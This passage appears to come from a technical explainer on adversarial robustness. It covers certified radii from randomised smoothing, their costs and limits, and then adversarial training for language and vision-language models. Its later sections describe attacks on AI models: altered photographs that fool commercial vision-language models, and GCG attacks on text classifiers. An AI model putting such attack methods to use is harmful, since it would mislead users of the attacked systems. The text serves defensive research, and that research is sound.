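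R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the smoothed classifier's label. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If all we know about the other classes is that they share the remaining probability, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9,

R = 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64.

The proof considers the worst base classifier that fits the known probability. Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. With two classes, the top class loses most if f has a straight boundary perpendicular to the shift. Its probability then falls to

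Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

In the example, a change of length 0.4 can't lower the probability from 0.9 to below 0.685, so class A still wins. The probability can't fall to one half unless the change is at least 0.64 long. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

For the two-input classifier at (0.5, 0.4), noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives class A a probability of 0.651 and a certified radius of 0.194, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. The masked twin has the same certified radius because the calculation uses only predicted labels.

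#### Sampling and small radii

The defender has to estimate p_A from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Even if all of 1,000 copies get the label A, we can say with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the radius is still only 1.91. Certifying an image can therefore take thousands of times as much computation as classifying it once.

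More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues report these results on ImageNet, using the best of their noise levels for each radius:

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These radii are small. Changing every value of a 224×224 colour image by 4/255 gives an L2 norm of 6.1, about twelve times the smallest radius in the table. If every value changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.5 covers only changes of less than about a third of one brightness step. The guarantee also does not cover rotation, cropping or blur that takes the image beyond the radius.

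### Noise that hides and noise that proves

Random resizing and noisy scores interfere with an attacker's measurements, but the attacker can remove much of the interference by averaging repeated measurements. A smoothed classifier already averages over noise, because it classifies each input by a vote over noisy copies. An attacker who does the same gets a better estimate of the vote and may find an adversarial example outside the certified radius. Within that radius, the certification theorem limits how far any change to the input can shift the vote, so a better gradient estimate does not help.

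The theorem also shows that resistance to random noise guarantees only limited resistance to an attack. On a 224×224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical L2 length of 194. Classifying 90% of such noisy copies correctly guarantees robustness only to perturbations of L2 length up to 0.64, about 1/300 of the noise's length.

Randomised defences without a certificate can also score highly. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a randomised model without adversarial training, tested against a version of AutoAttack that averages 20 random draws per gradient. That is higher than the top score on RobustBench, which excludes randomised models because their noise often hinders attacks without adding much robustness. DiffPure's original score fell sharply under better attacks, so this result needs a similarly thorough test.

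### Large vision-language models

There is little evidence yet that adversarial training can protect large vision-language models. Zhang and colleagues, who fooled commercial models with altered photographs in May 2026, call visual robustness a practical and "still largely unsolved" safety problem. They add that training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because the model's answers faithfully reflect its misreading of the image. Their attacks show that current models lack robustness, but not that adversarial training would fail on them.

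The compute needed for adversarial training is a serious obstacle. The leading CIFAR-10 model only sorts tiny pictures into ten classes, yet its training used about a fortieth of the compute that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for Llama 7B, a language model with 6.7 billion weights. Adversarially training a whole vision-language model from scratch could multiply an already enormous compute requirement. It takes less compute to train only the image encoder, so that small changes to a picture barely move its embedding. Zhang and colleagues' attack relies on such changes moving the embedding.

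Results from text are more encouraging about the compute that adversarial training needs. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adversarially trained spam classifiers built on Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The compute needed to bring the success rate of GCG, a gradient-guided attack on text, below 10% grew roughly as the model's size to the power 0.6, while the compute for the original training grew in direct proportion to size. A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times as much compute for its defence, which is a smaller share of the total. When the training used a weaker attack that picks random tokens, no model reached the target.

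The same exponent may not apply to a vision-language model, which can answer almost any question about an image, whereas a spam classifier has only two possible answers. But partial robustness could still be useful, because Zhang and colleagues almost never got a model to name a chosen person with a perturbation budget of 4/255. An encoder that forced attackers to make larger changes would make the altered photographs easier for people to notice.
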